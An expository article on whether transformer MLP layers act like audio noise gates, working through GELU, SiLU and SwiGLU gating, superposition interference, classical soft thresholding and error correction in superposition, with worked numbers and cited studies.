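# MLP neurons as threshold amplifiers: how GELU-style nonlinearities suppress small activations and pass large ones

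## What are a feed-forward layer and a noise gate?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Researchers have had more trouble explaining feed-forward layers than attention layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) mainly studied models without feed-forward layers, partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". One proposal is that a feed-forward layer works like a noise gate, an audio device that silences faint sounds and lets loud ones pass.

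### One token through one layer

The vector that a transformer keeps for each token goes by the name of residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues describe it, the stream is simply a running sum, made up of the token's initial embedding and whatever every layer so far has added. Layers read from it through a linear map and write to it by addition, so information stays there until some later layer subtracts it. A feed-forward layer takes the stream x and returns

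x + W_out·σ(W_in·x + b) + c

where W_in and W_out are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, gives the sizes for GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model: x has 768 entries and the layer has 3,072 hidden units, or neurons. The model's twelve feed-forward layers hold about 57 million parameters, nearly half the total.

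In the phrase "the river bank", attention may have copied some information about "river" into the vector for the token "bank" before that vector reaches the feed-forward layer. Each neuron in the layer then takes the dot product of the vector with its own input weights, which are one row of W_in, and adds its bias, which is one entry of b. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, usually written z. For a neuron whose input weights match the idea of land beside water, the dot product might be 4 and the bias −1, giving a pre-activation of 3.

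The layer then applies σ to each neuron's pre-activation. In GPT-2, σ is GELU, the function z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. GELU turns the neuron's pre-activation of 3 into 2.996, leaving it almost unchanged. For a token about high-street banks, the same neuron might have a pre-activation of −3, which GELU turns into −0.004. Next, the layer multiplies each neuron's result by that neuron's column of output weights in W_out, sums the 3,072 products, adds c, and adds the total to the original x. The equation omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it reaches the neurons.

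The bias can act as a threshold. With a bias of −1, a neuron's pre-activation rises above zero only when the dot product exceeds 1. In practice, the parameter b often contributes little to the threshold. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, found that the residual stream contains a component that hardly changes across ordinary texts. The dot product of a neuron's input weights with that component acts as a second, hidden bias. In the middle layers of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the hidden bias was about 50 times as large as the explicit one. Some newer models, including Qwen2.5, have no explicit bias here.

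### Features, directions and interference

A direction is a unit vector in the residual stream's space, and the signal along it is a single number, the stream's projection onto that vector. Much interpretability research assumes that models represent properties of their input ("this text is in French", "this noun is plural") as directions. These properties are called features, though the term is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

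A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to give each feature its own direction, even when it has more features than dimensions. This causes interference, where an active feature produces a spurious signal along the directions of other features.

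*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three features in a plane. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, like arrows pointing at twelve, four and eight on a clock face. If the twelve o'clock feature is active with strength 2 and the others are absent, the activation is an arrow of length 2 pointing straight up. Projecting it onto the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1, although the true values are 2, 0 and 0. Applying the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers the true values exactly.

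The repair works only while features are sparse, with few active at once. If the features at twelve and four o'clock are both active with strength 2, each reads as 1. If all three features are equally active, their arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

In general the reading along feature i's unit direction wᵢ is

fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

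where the f's are the true strengths and the sum runs over all the other features j. On the clock face every term of that sum is negative or zero, which is lucky. Five arrows arranged as a regular pentagon are less convenient, and Elhage and colleagues saw a small network learn exactly this arrangement when its five features were rarely active. A feature of strength 1 now leaks +0.31 onto each of its two neighbours, and zeroing negative numbers does not touch a positive leak. Subtracting 0.31 before zeroing does remove it, but the real signal also falls, from 1 to 0.69. Shi and colleagues describe this as a trade that the network has to strike: a negative bias clears away small cross-talk and shrinks genuine signals along with it.

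### Noise gates and expanders

Sound engineers face a similar problem. A microphone beside a snare drum also picks up the nearby kick drum. The leaked sound is quieter than the snare, so the engineer runs the microphone through a noise gate and sets the threshold between the two levels. The gate passes sound above the threshold unchanged and turns down sound below it, often to silence.

Gain is the output divided by the input. Engineers usually state it in decibels, a scale on which a tenfold change in amplitude is 20 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio is the strength of the wanted signal divided by the strength of the noise. An ordinary amplifier cannot improve that ratio, since it multiplies both by the same factor. A gate can reduce the noise between snare strokes, but while it is open, sound leaking from the kick drum still passes through with the snare.

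An expander is a milder version of a noise gate. DSP Concepts' *DownwardExpanderCore*, the documentation for an audio software module, describes an expander with a gain of 1 above the threshold. Below the threshold, each decibel drop in the input lowers the output by a fixed number of decibels, called the ratio. With a ratio of 2, a sound 20 dB below the threshold comes out 40 dB below it, so an amplitude of a tenth of the threshold becomes a hundredth. With a ratio of 100, the expander is effectively a gate. Upward expanders leave quiet sounds alone and make loud ones louder.

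Local gain is how much the output changes per small change in the input. It can differ from plain gain. For example, if an expander with a ratio of 2 receives a sound at half the expander's threshold, it outputs a quarter of the threshold. The gain there is one half, but the local gain is 1.

In the transformer version of this analogy, a large component along a direction counts as signal and a small one as noise. A noise gate, or threshold amplifier, is anything that passes the large component and attenuates the small one. A linear map cannot do this because its gain along any direction is the same for every input, so the nonlinearity σ must do it.

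The analogy is inexact in places. A studio gate follows the level of a sound over time and opens and closes gradually, but a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. The DSP Concepts module takes the absolute value of the sound as its input, so strong swings in either direction open it, whereas a GELU neuron opens only for large positive pre-activations and shuts for large negative ones. The analogy also assumes that every small component is noise, though a feature can be weakly but truly present.

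### Gating by a neuron and gating by a layer

A single neuron's gating of its own pre-activation follows almost directly from the shape of GELU, provided that the pre-activations range widely enough. The output is near zero for strongly negative pre-activations and near the pre-activation itself for strongly positive ones. Balogh treats this as well known. It is a different claim, which does not follow from the shape of GELU, that a whole layer gates a direction in the residual stream, so that a large component along the direction leaves the layer amplified relative to a small one.

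The main reason is that a neuron need not write where it reads. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the two sets of weights. Suppose a neuron detects the direction that stands for "the next word is *review*". If its output weights point the same way, it adds more of that direction to the stream, and they call it an enrichment neuron. If the output weights point the opposite way it is a depletion neuron, which removes what it has found. If they are perpendicular to the input weights, the neuron writes something else entirely. Across 12 models, enrichment neurons dominated in the early-middle layers, and later layers tended more towards depletion. (These models use a newer kind of neuron that reads two directions and multiplies the results, but the distinction carries over.)

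The effect on the layer is easy to compute. Leaving layer normalisation aside, the layer's local gain along a unit direction u is

1 + Σ (r·u) σ′(z) (w·u)

summed over all neurons, where r and w are a neuron's input and output weights and σ′(z) is the slope of σ at its pre-activation. For GELU the slope is close to 0 when z is strongly negative and close to 1 when z is strongly positive. Consider a layer with a single neuron that reads along u with weight 1. If it also writes along u with weight 1, the local gain goes from 1 to 2 as the neuron opens. If it writes along −u, the gain goes from 1 to 0, and the layer resembles a limiter, the device that caps loud sounds. If it writes at right angles to u, the gain stays at 1 throughout. The neuron is an equally good gate in all three cases, and only in the case of enrichment is the layer a noise gate for u.

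The 1 at the front of the formula comes from the x that the layer adds back in. A small component therefore stays in the residual stream at full size even when every neuron is closed. To make strong signals larger relative to weak ones, the layer has to boost the strong ones, as an upward expander does, or write the negative of the weak ones.

With 3,072 neurons in the sum, the behavior of a single neuron is even less reliable as a guide to how the layer treats a direction. Many neurons that each read a little of u can together gate it even if none of them detects it alone, and neurons that gate sharply can cancel one another out. Evidence about neurons, such as Balogh's, therefore does not settle what happens to directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests directions by perturbing a model's activations along candidate feature directions and measuring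 the response.

### Choosing directions and measuring gain

The formula for local gain summarizes the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output of the layer with respect to every input. If the layer were linear, its Jacobian would be the same for all inputs, so any difference between the Jacobians at two tokens comes from the nonlinearity.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is one source of directions to test. It finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. It returns at most one direction per dimension, so it cannot list all the features of a model in superposition, as Shi and colleagues note.

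A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that gets around this limit by learning to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. The dictionary is a lossy estimate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

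Whitening rescales activations so that every direction has equal variance and no two are correlated. After whitening, "large" means large compared with how much activations usually vary along that direction, so thresholds are comparable across directions.

The amplification score, proposed in 2026, combines several of these ideas. It is a direction's average local gain when the signal along it is above a threshold, minus its average local gain when the signal is below. It is disputed whether a high score reflects computation that the model has learned or only the shape of the distribution of activations along that direction.

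## What does GELU do to small and large inputs?

Transformers have mostly used three functions for σ, the nonlinearity that has to do any gating in a feed-forward layer. The original transformer had ReLU, GPT-2 has GELU, and many newer models have SiLU (also known as Swish) inside a neuron with two sets of input weights. All three functions multiply the pre-activation by a number between 0 and 1, which works as the gate:

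ReLU(z) = z · (1 if z > 0, otherwise 0)

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z · s(z), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

ReLU's gate jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. GELU's gate is Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so it rises gradually from 0 to 1. SiLU's gate, the logistic function s(z), rises even more gradually.

The table lists values of all three functions, along with GELU's gate and slope. GELU's slope is Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the standard normal density (the bell curve).

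| z | ReLU(z) | SiLU(z) | GELU(z) | GELU(z)/z = Φ(z) | Slope of GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.142 | −0.004 | 0.001 | −0.012 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.269 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.540 | 0.580 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.858 | 2.996 | 0.999 | 1.012 |

### Small positive inputs are halved

At the two ends of the table, GELU does what a noise gate should do. But it reduces a small input of 0.1 only to 0.054, roughly half, whereas a studio gate would silence it. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) states that for positive inputs, the gates of GELU and SiLU never fall below one half. Since they never rise above 1 either, the factor by which GELU multiplies a large positive input is at most twice the factor for a small one.

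GELU helps little with the pentagon of five features, where an active feature of strength 1 leaks 0.31 onto each neighbor. It turns the 1 into 0.84 and the 0.31 into 0.19, which only raises the ratio of signal to leak from 3.2 to 4.4.

Close to zero, GELU(z) is approximately z/2 + 0.4z². If all of a layer's pre-activations were tiny, the squared term would hardly matter, and the layer would be almost linear, with half the gain. But neurons in this range can also use the squared term to do arithmetic with small signals, without any gating. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, proved that a transformer can multiply two small numbers this way. The quantity GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y), scaled up by about 1.25, is very nearly xy. For x = y = 0.1, it gives 0.0099 instead of the exact 0.01.

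As z falls below zero, GELU dips to a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and then climbs back towards zero. SiLU has a deeper and wider dip, with a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28 (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017, *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*). At z = −3, SiLU's output is still 35 times as large in magnitude as GELU's. These negative outputs may matter to a trained model, since *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found that clamping negative pre-activations in certain neurons damages grammar.

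### In what sense GELU amplifies

GELU never makes a number larger, because its gate is always below 1. Its slope does exceed 1, though only slightly. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) has a short proof. The slope itself changes at the rate φ(z)(2 − z²), which is positive between −√2 and √2 and negative outside that range. The slope therefore bottoms out at z = −1.41, with a value of −0.129, and peaks at z = 1.41, with a value of 1.129. (An earlier analysis, *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023), gives 1.084 as the upper bound, which is too low: at z = 1.2 the slope is already 1.118.)

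The same proof uses the fact that the slopes at z and −z always add up to 1, as they do in the table for 3 and −3. The slope is zero at the bottom of the dip, near −0.75, so it must be exactly 1 at the mirror point, near 0.75. Nearly all of the shift from suppressing small input changes to passing them on happens between these two points, in a band 1.5 wide. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) finds that the slope changes fastest at zero.

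GELU therefore never magnifies a small change in its input by more than about 13%, so "amplifier" has to be a relative term. The LessWrong post *in search of natural features*, which proposed the amplification score, uses it to describe a gap between large and small signals. Any absolute boost comes from the weights. For example, a neuron with an input weight of 6 and an output weight of 2 multiplies a large positive signal by 12, and GELU contributes a factor of 1 to that product.

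The weights also determine what counts as large. GELU's gate is always mostly shut at a pre-activation of −2 and mostly open at 2, but an input weight of 30 turns a residual-stream component of 0.1 into a pre-activation of 3. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by ten and dividing its output weights by ten leaves its response to large signals unchanged but makes its gate ten times as sharp, so the neuron behaves very nearly like a ReLU. Training can therefore give every neuron its own sharpness. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) makes sharpness an explicit factor κ inside SiLU's gate, s(κz). Most models leave κ at 1, and GELU is close to a SiLU with κ = 1.7.

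### A gate with a random threshold

In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) started from dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. In ordinary dropout, the chance of being zeroed does not depend on what the neuron has computed. In their version, a neuron outputs its pre-activation z with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and otherwise outputs zero. They chose the normal distribution because neurons' inputs tend to follow one, particularly in networks that normalise them. The average output of this random gate is z·Φ(z), and GELU outputs that average every time.

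Hendrycks and Gimpel report that they trained competitive networks for recognising handwritten digits and speech sounds with the random gate as the only nonlinearity. The averaged version did slightly better than ReLU on most of their tasks. On the CIFAR-10 image set, for example, its error was 7.89%, against 8.16% for ReLU. When they added random noise to the digit images, GELU networks were at least as robust as ReLU networks. That test gives little support to the noise-gate proposal, because noise in pixels differs from interference between features.

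Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, keeps the formula but moves the randomness into the threshold of a hard gate. The gate passes z unchanged when z exceeds a threshold T and outputs zero otherwise. If T is drawn afresh from the standard normal distribution each time, the gate opens with probability Φ(z), and its average output is again GELU. This interpretation brings GELU much closer to a noise gate, because it treats GELU as the average of many ideal gates with different thresholds. It also explains the dip, because T is sometimes negative and a negative input can then exceed it. An input of −0.75 does so 23% of the time, so the average output is 23% of −0.75, or about −0.17.

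Other distributions for the threshold give other activation functions of the form zF(z), where F(z) is the probability that the threshold lies below z. A threshold fixed at zero gives ReLU, and a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, gives SiLU. A threshold distributed uniformly between −3 and 3 gives hard swish, which some image models for mobile phones use.

Rossi's reading reinterprets a formula, and he says that the threshold view leaves the average unchanged. A running GELU layer is deterministic. The reading raises the question of how often pre-activations in real networks lie far enough from zero that the uncertainty about the threshold no longer matters.

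### Where pre-activations fall

GELU's gate never fully opens or shuts, so Rossi used a substitute whose gate does. For an input z, it outputs 0 when z is below −β, z when z is above β, and z(z + β)/(2β) in between. This is the average output of a gate that passes z only when z exceeds a threshold drawn uniformly between −β and β. With β ≈ 1.25, the function has the same slope and curvature as GELU at zero. Rossi trained small networks with it from scratch, five times each, and counted the pre-activations in each region on held-out data.

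| Network and data | Closed (below −1.25) | Transition | Open (above 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-100 images | 9.4% | 88.6% | 2.0% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 images | 10.3% | 87.4% | 2.3% |
| Language model, Tiny Shakespeare | 4.4% | 95.4% | 0.18% |
| Language model, TinyStories | 20.2% | 79.4% | 0.35% |
| Language model, WikiText-2 | 11.7% | 88.1% | 0.18% |

An MLP-Mixer is an image network built from feed-forward layers without attention. The middle column holds at least 79% of the pre-activations in every network, so for most neurons at most moments, the gate is partly open rather than fully open or closed.

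The other two columns fit the noise-gate idea better. If pre-activations followed the standard normal distribution, about 10.5% would lie in the closed region and the same share in the open one. In the language models, the open share is 30 to 60 times smaller. At that rate, only about five to eleven of the 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 small would be fully open for a given token. A layer whose neurons detect rare features would look roughly like this, though it should also have far more fully closed neurons.

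Rossi reports the number of pre-activations in each column but not the sizes of the resulting outputs, which may also overstate the middle column's importance. On the negative side of the transition region, Rossi's function outputs at most 0.16 in magnitude. One open neuron with a pre-activation of 4 contributes as much as 25 neurons at that extreme, if their output weights are equal. The few open neurons could therefore account for much of the layer's output, even with hundreds of others in the transition region.

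He also made the width a learned parameter, β, shared by all layers. It stayed near 1.25 in the MLP-Mixer and fell to 0.70, 1.02 and 0.89 in the three language models, where 74% to 88% of pre-activations were still in the narrower transition region. With β fixed at 3, at least 97% of pre-activations were in the transition region in every network, and the networks predicted worse. On WikiText-2, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 90.8, against 82.8 with a β of 1.25. So a gate can be too gradual. It is less clear whether a gate can be too sharp, since ReLU, the sharpest gate, did worse than GELU on WikiText-2 but better on Tiny Shakespeare. Training dynamics could explain these differences as well as any need to remove noise, and the language models had only four to six blocks.

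GELU is close to z above 1 and close to 0 below −3, so it is approximately linear over most of its possible input range, as *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) notes. But if larger models resemble Rossi's, most pre-activations fall in the short interval where it curves.

### The bias sets the threshold

A neuron can use its bias to shift the center of its gate away from zero. Suppose a direction in the residual stream carries interference of 0.16 when its feature is absent and a signal of 1 when it is present, and a neuron reads the direction with an input weight of 6. With no bias, the pre-activations are 0.96 and 6, and GELU returns 0.80 and 6.0. The signal is 6.25 times as large as the interference before GELU and 7.5 times as large after it, only a slight improvement.

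With a bias of −3, the pre-activations become −2.04 and 3. GELU returns about −0.04 and 3.0, so the signal is about 71 times the size of the noise. The threshold is now at a component of 0.5, where 6 times the component equals 3, and it lies between the noise and signal components. Doubling the weight to 12 and the bias to −6 keeps the threshold at 0.5 but sharpens the gate, raising the ratio above 60,000.

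The slopes differ just as much. With the bias, GELU's slope is −0.08 at the noise and 1.01 at the signal. Without the bias, the slopes are 1.07 and 1.00, so local gain is slightly higher for the noise than for the signal. The unbiased neuron is therefore a weak threshold amplifier only when measured by plain gain, which slightly favors the signal.

As with the pentagon, the bias also shrinks the signal, from 6 to 3. One function in Rossi's family avoids this, as a studio gate does. It uses a random threshold centered on 3, giving z·Φ(z − 3), which reduces 0.96 to 0.02 but leaves 6 almost unchanged at 5.99. An ordinary GELU neuron cannot compute this function, because its bias shifts the signal along with the gate. Larger output weights can restore the signal's size, but the bias still subtracts the same amount from every signal, so weaker signals lose a larger share.

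A bias can also switch the gating off. Akyürek and colleagues point out that GELU passes its input through when the bias is large and positive. With a bias of 5, inputs of 0.1 and 1 give 5.1 and 6, and a later layer that subtracts the 5 recovers both inputs at their original relative sizes. Whether a GELU neuron thresholds, multiplies or copies depends on its bias, including the hidden bias that Tuomi found in the residual stream.

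### Gates with their own weights

Most current language models have replaced the GELU neuron. *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted design, with Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral as examples. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced it as

W_out·(SiLU(W_gate·x) ⊙ W_in·x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights and takes two dot products with the residual stream, a gate value g and an input value u. Its output is SiLU(g)·u. In a GELU neuron a single number is both the signal and the thing that opens the gate. A SwiGLU neuron learns the two separately. GEGLU, which Google's Gemma models use, is the same design with GELU in place of SiLU.

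Shazeer compared the designs at equal numbers of parameters, cutting the neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to offset the third matrix. The logarithm of perplexity fell from 1.679 with GELU to 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. A version that multiplied the two projections without any activation function reached 1.648, which was also better than GELU. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the multiplication rather than from any threshold. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theoretical reasons poorly understood.

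Because g and u are separate, the neuron applies a threshold only to g. For any fixed g, the output is u times a constant, so weak and strong values of u get the same gain. Sound engineers have an equivalent noise gate, which opens when a different microphone picks up a sound. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that the two sets of input weights are nearly perpendicular in the models it surveyed, so g and u respond to different directions in the input. In one neuron from Gemma 3 4B, g was positive for most of the large activations, while u was positive about as often as negative.

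If both sets of weights did read the same direction, the neuron would greatly increase the ratio of large signals to small ones, even without a bias. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *PowLU* that its output then approaches z² for large positive z. An input of 3 gives 8.6 and an input of 0.1 gives 0.005, so a ratio of 30 between the inputs becomes about 1,600 between the outputs. Unlike GELU, this function can return an output larger than its input, and Jiang and colleagues blame it for extreme values that destabilize training at low numerical precision.

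*Nonlinearity-Aware LoRA* (Yuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the size of the neuron's output changes as the layer's input grows, in the general case where g and u differ but both grow in proportion to the input. If the input grows by 1%, the size of the output grows by about 2% when g is near zero or very large, and by at most 2.3%, when g is 1.28. It grows by only 1% when g is −1.28, and it shrinks when g is strongly negative. Layer normalisation mostly stops the whole input from growing, so in practice these figures apply to a component of the input that affects both g and u.

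A closed gate can also let more through in this design. SiLU never falls below −0.28, but the neuron multiplies it by u, which has no limit. With g at −1.28 and u at −5, for example, the output is +1.4. For this reason, *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of both g and u. In one neuron of the model OLMo-7B, the most interpretable activations were those where both were negative.

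## Why would a network need to suppress small signals?

A language model's residual stream has hundreds of dimensions and may hold tens of thousands of features. Each leak is then much smaller than with three or five features in a plane, but there are far more leaks.

### How much interference to expect

Suppose n features have random unit directions in d dimensions. The dot product of two such directions averages zero. Its variance is 1/d, because a random unit vector's squared projections onto d perpendicular axes sum to 1 and have equal expected values. If k features are active with strength 1, the reading along an inactive feature's direction is a sum of k of these dot products. Their variances add, so the reading has a standard deviation of √(k/d). In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from the same estimate and prove that the readings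 of active features have nearly the same spread, around a value close to 1.

GPT-2 small has d = 768. Nobody knows how many features it represents, so this example assumes 20,000, with 20 active on a given token. One active feature leaks about 0.036 onto a typical other direction. Twenty active features together produce interference with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a true signal of 1 is about six times the typical interference on any single direction. But the squared interference, summed over all 20,000 directions, is about 520, compared with 20 for the signals. A layer that used every reading linearly would take in about 26 times as much noise energy as signal energy.

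A threshold of 0.5 removes nearly all of that noise. An inactive feature's reading must be at least 3.1 standard deviations above zero to pass, and about 19 of the 19,980 inactive features meet that condition. The squared readings of those 19 add up to about 6. But only 20 active features pass, so about half of the features that pass are false positives. The table shows the results for other thresholds.

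| Threshold | Inactive features that pass | Active features lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 630 | under 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The best compromise is near 0.65, with a little under one mistake per token on average.

A network that chose better directions than random ones would, on average, reduce cross-talk between features by almost nothing. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that if a linear readout returns each feature's own strength correctly, the mean squared cross-talk is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). For 20,000 features in 768 dimensions, that minimum is 0.00125, and random directions already achieve 0.00130. The best arrangement would therefore lower the standard deviation only from 0.161 to 0.158. Borobia and colleagues also examined 40 released decoder matrices, most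 of them from sparse autoencoders. Even with the best linear readout, their cross-talk was 0.6% to 20% above the minimum, so √(k/d) slightly underestimates cross-talk for the features that researchers extract in practice.

The minimum is an average over all pairs of features, so a network could go below it where it matters by keeping features that often occur together further apart. The estimate also assumes that features are independent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) points out that most work on superposition has studied this idealized case, with sparse and uncorrelated features. If two features usually appear together, a leak from one to the other is partly correct, and a filter that removed it would throw away information.

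### The classical threshold

In 1994, the statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone studied a version of this problem. They considered n unknown numbers, most of them zero, each observed with normal noise of standard deviation σ. The largest of n pure noise values is very likely to be below σ√(2 ln n), so they used this as a threshold. They set every observation smaller than it in magnitude to zero and moved the rest towards zero by the threshold amount, a procedure called soft thresholding. They proved that its total squared error is within a factor of roughly 2 ln n of the error achievable by knowing in advance which observations to keep.

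With σ = 0.16 and n = 20,000, their threshold is 0.72, the last row of the table. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.72 applies exactly this rule to positive signals. This cuts the total squared error from about 520 to about 11, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from shrinking the 20 real signals. Returning zero for every feature would give an error of 20, so by this measure even that is much better than passing everything on.

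A threshold of 0.5 exceeds √(k/d)·√(2 ln n) only if the dimension d is greater than 8k ln n, which is about 1,600 in the example. With 768 dimensions, the same threshold is safe for about ten active features. The total number of features matters less than the number active because it enters through a logarithm. Raising the total from 20,000 to a million increases the required dimension from 1,600 to 2,200.

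Donoho and Johnstone assumed independent noise, but the 20,000 readings here all come from the same 768 numbers. Li and colleagues found that this sharing makes errors cluster, so a few inputs produce many errors at once. They also studied a harder task, in which a single layer must detect whether both features in every pair are active. With the numbers above, their formulas require roughly 2,800 to 4,100 dimensions, depending on how strictly errors are counted and whether the bias is tuned. The formulas are limits for large k, so they are only a rough guide at k = 20.

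### Why superposition needs a nonlinearity

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of the form

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x lists the strengths of the features, W squeezes them into fewer dimensions, Wᵀ reads them back out and b is a vector of biases. The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and that its strength when active is uniform between 0 and 1.

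The network could store the first feature and ignore the second, which gives an average squared error of p/3, all of it from the second feature. It could instead store both, with the first pointing up and the second pointing down. If only the first is active, with strength 0.8, the readings are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0. Errors now arise only when both features are active, and the average squared error is p²/3. For features that are active 1% of the time, storing both makes the error a hundred times smaller.

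Without the ReLU, the advantage disappears. The leak of −0.8 stays, and the best the network can do is halve both readings, which brings the error back to about p/3. Packing is therefore worthwhile only when the network can remove the interference and the features are sparse.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence on sparsity with five features in a plane. When features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, whose leaks are all negative. It stored all five only at 90% sparsity, in the pentagon whose positive leaks require a negative bias.

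These toy networks apply the ReLU after reading the features back out, so they have one ReLU per feature. A layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so it could not give each of 20,000 features its own threshold. If it filters interference from that many features, some neurons must handle more than one.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how neurons could share computation in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They treat each feature as either on (1) or off (0), and call it well represented if a linear readout is within some small ε of its value on every input. Their basic task is to compute the logical AND of every pair among m features with far fewer neurons than pairs.

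In one construction, each neuron reads a small random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. A single active feature brings the pre-activation only to zero, so the neuron outputs zero unless at least two are active. A later layer detects whether features A and B are both active by averaging all the neurons that read both. Some of these neurons also fire for other pairs, but those pairs differ from neuron to neuron, so averaging dilutes their contributions.

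One such layer leaves a small error in every output. The next layer takes those outputs as its inputs, and its own error can be several times larger. If each layer doubled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would pass 0.5 after six layers, at which point on and off are no longer distinguishable. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert an error-correction layer after every layer that computes. It works in three steps:

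1. It reads every feature with a linear map, interference included.
2. It assigns each feature a random set of neurons and adds the feature's reading to each of them, with a random sign. Because the signs are random, the errors that reach any one neuron partly cancel.
3. It rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

The rounding uses pairs of ReLUs. The step from 0 to 1, for example, is 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3), which is flat below 1/3, rises with a slope of 3, and is flat again above 2/3. This removes any error smaller than 1/3. The function suppresses small readings like a noise gate and also caps large ones, so a reading of 1.2 becomes 1. The output features still share too few dimensions, so reading them produces new interference of about √(k/d), ignoring logarithmic factors. The layer therefore returns the noise to its starting level before the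 next computation.

With this design, a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit with up to about d^1.5 features per layer and almost any practical depth. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit, and half of its layers only remove noise.

The proof assumes that features are binary, that only a few are active at each stage, and that the network is a plain stack of feed-forward layers without a residual stream. Its results also describe what happens as networks become very large. In the AND construction, for instance, each neuron reads a given feature with probability log²m/√d. For m = 20,000 features and d = 3,072 neurons, this is about 1.8, which is not a valid probability, so the construction does not apply at the size of GPT-2 small. Rounding would also erase a real feature with a strength of 0.3. The argument gives a good reason for deep networks to suppress small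 errors, but it leaves open whether language models meet its assumptions.

### Storing features is cheaper than computing with them

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that, for a broad class of tasks, a network that computes m′ output features in superposition needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits of parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons.

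A counting argument proves the bound for networks that must never make a mistake. Suppose a network must rearrange m features into some chosen order. There are m! possible orders, and each requires different parameters. Since B bits can specify at most 2^B different networks, B must be at least log₂(m!), or roughly m log₂ m. For 20,000 features that is about 257,000 bits, or 13 per feature. A feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, with 4.7 million parameters, has more than enough capacity. Adler and Shavit extend the bound to networks that sometimes make mistakes. Their bound holds for any architecture or activation function, and even when only two input features are active at a time.

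They also designed a network that comes close to the bound. It computes m′ pairwise ANDs with about √m′ log m′ neurons, provided that only a fixed number of inputs are active. Its outputs are exact, so any number of these networks can be chained without errors building up. Hänni and colleagues' construction needs more neurons, on the order of m′^(2/3).

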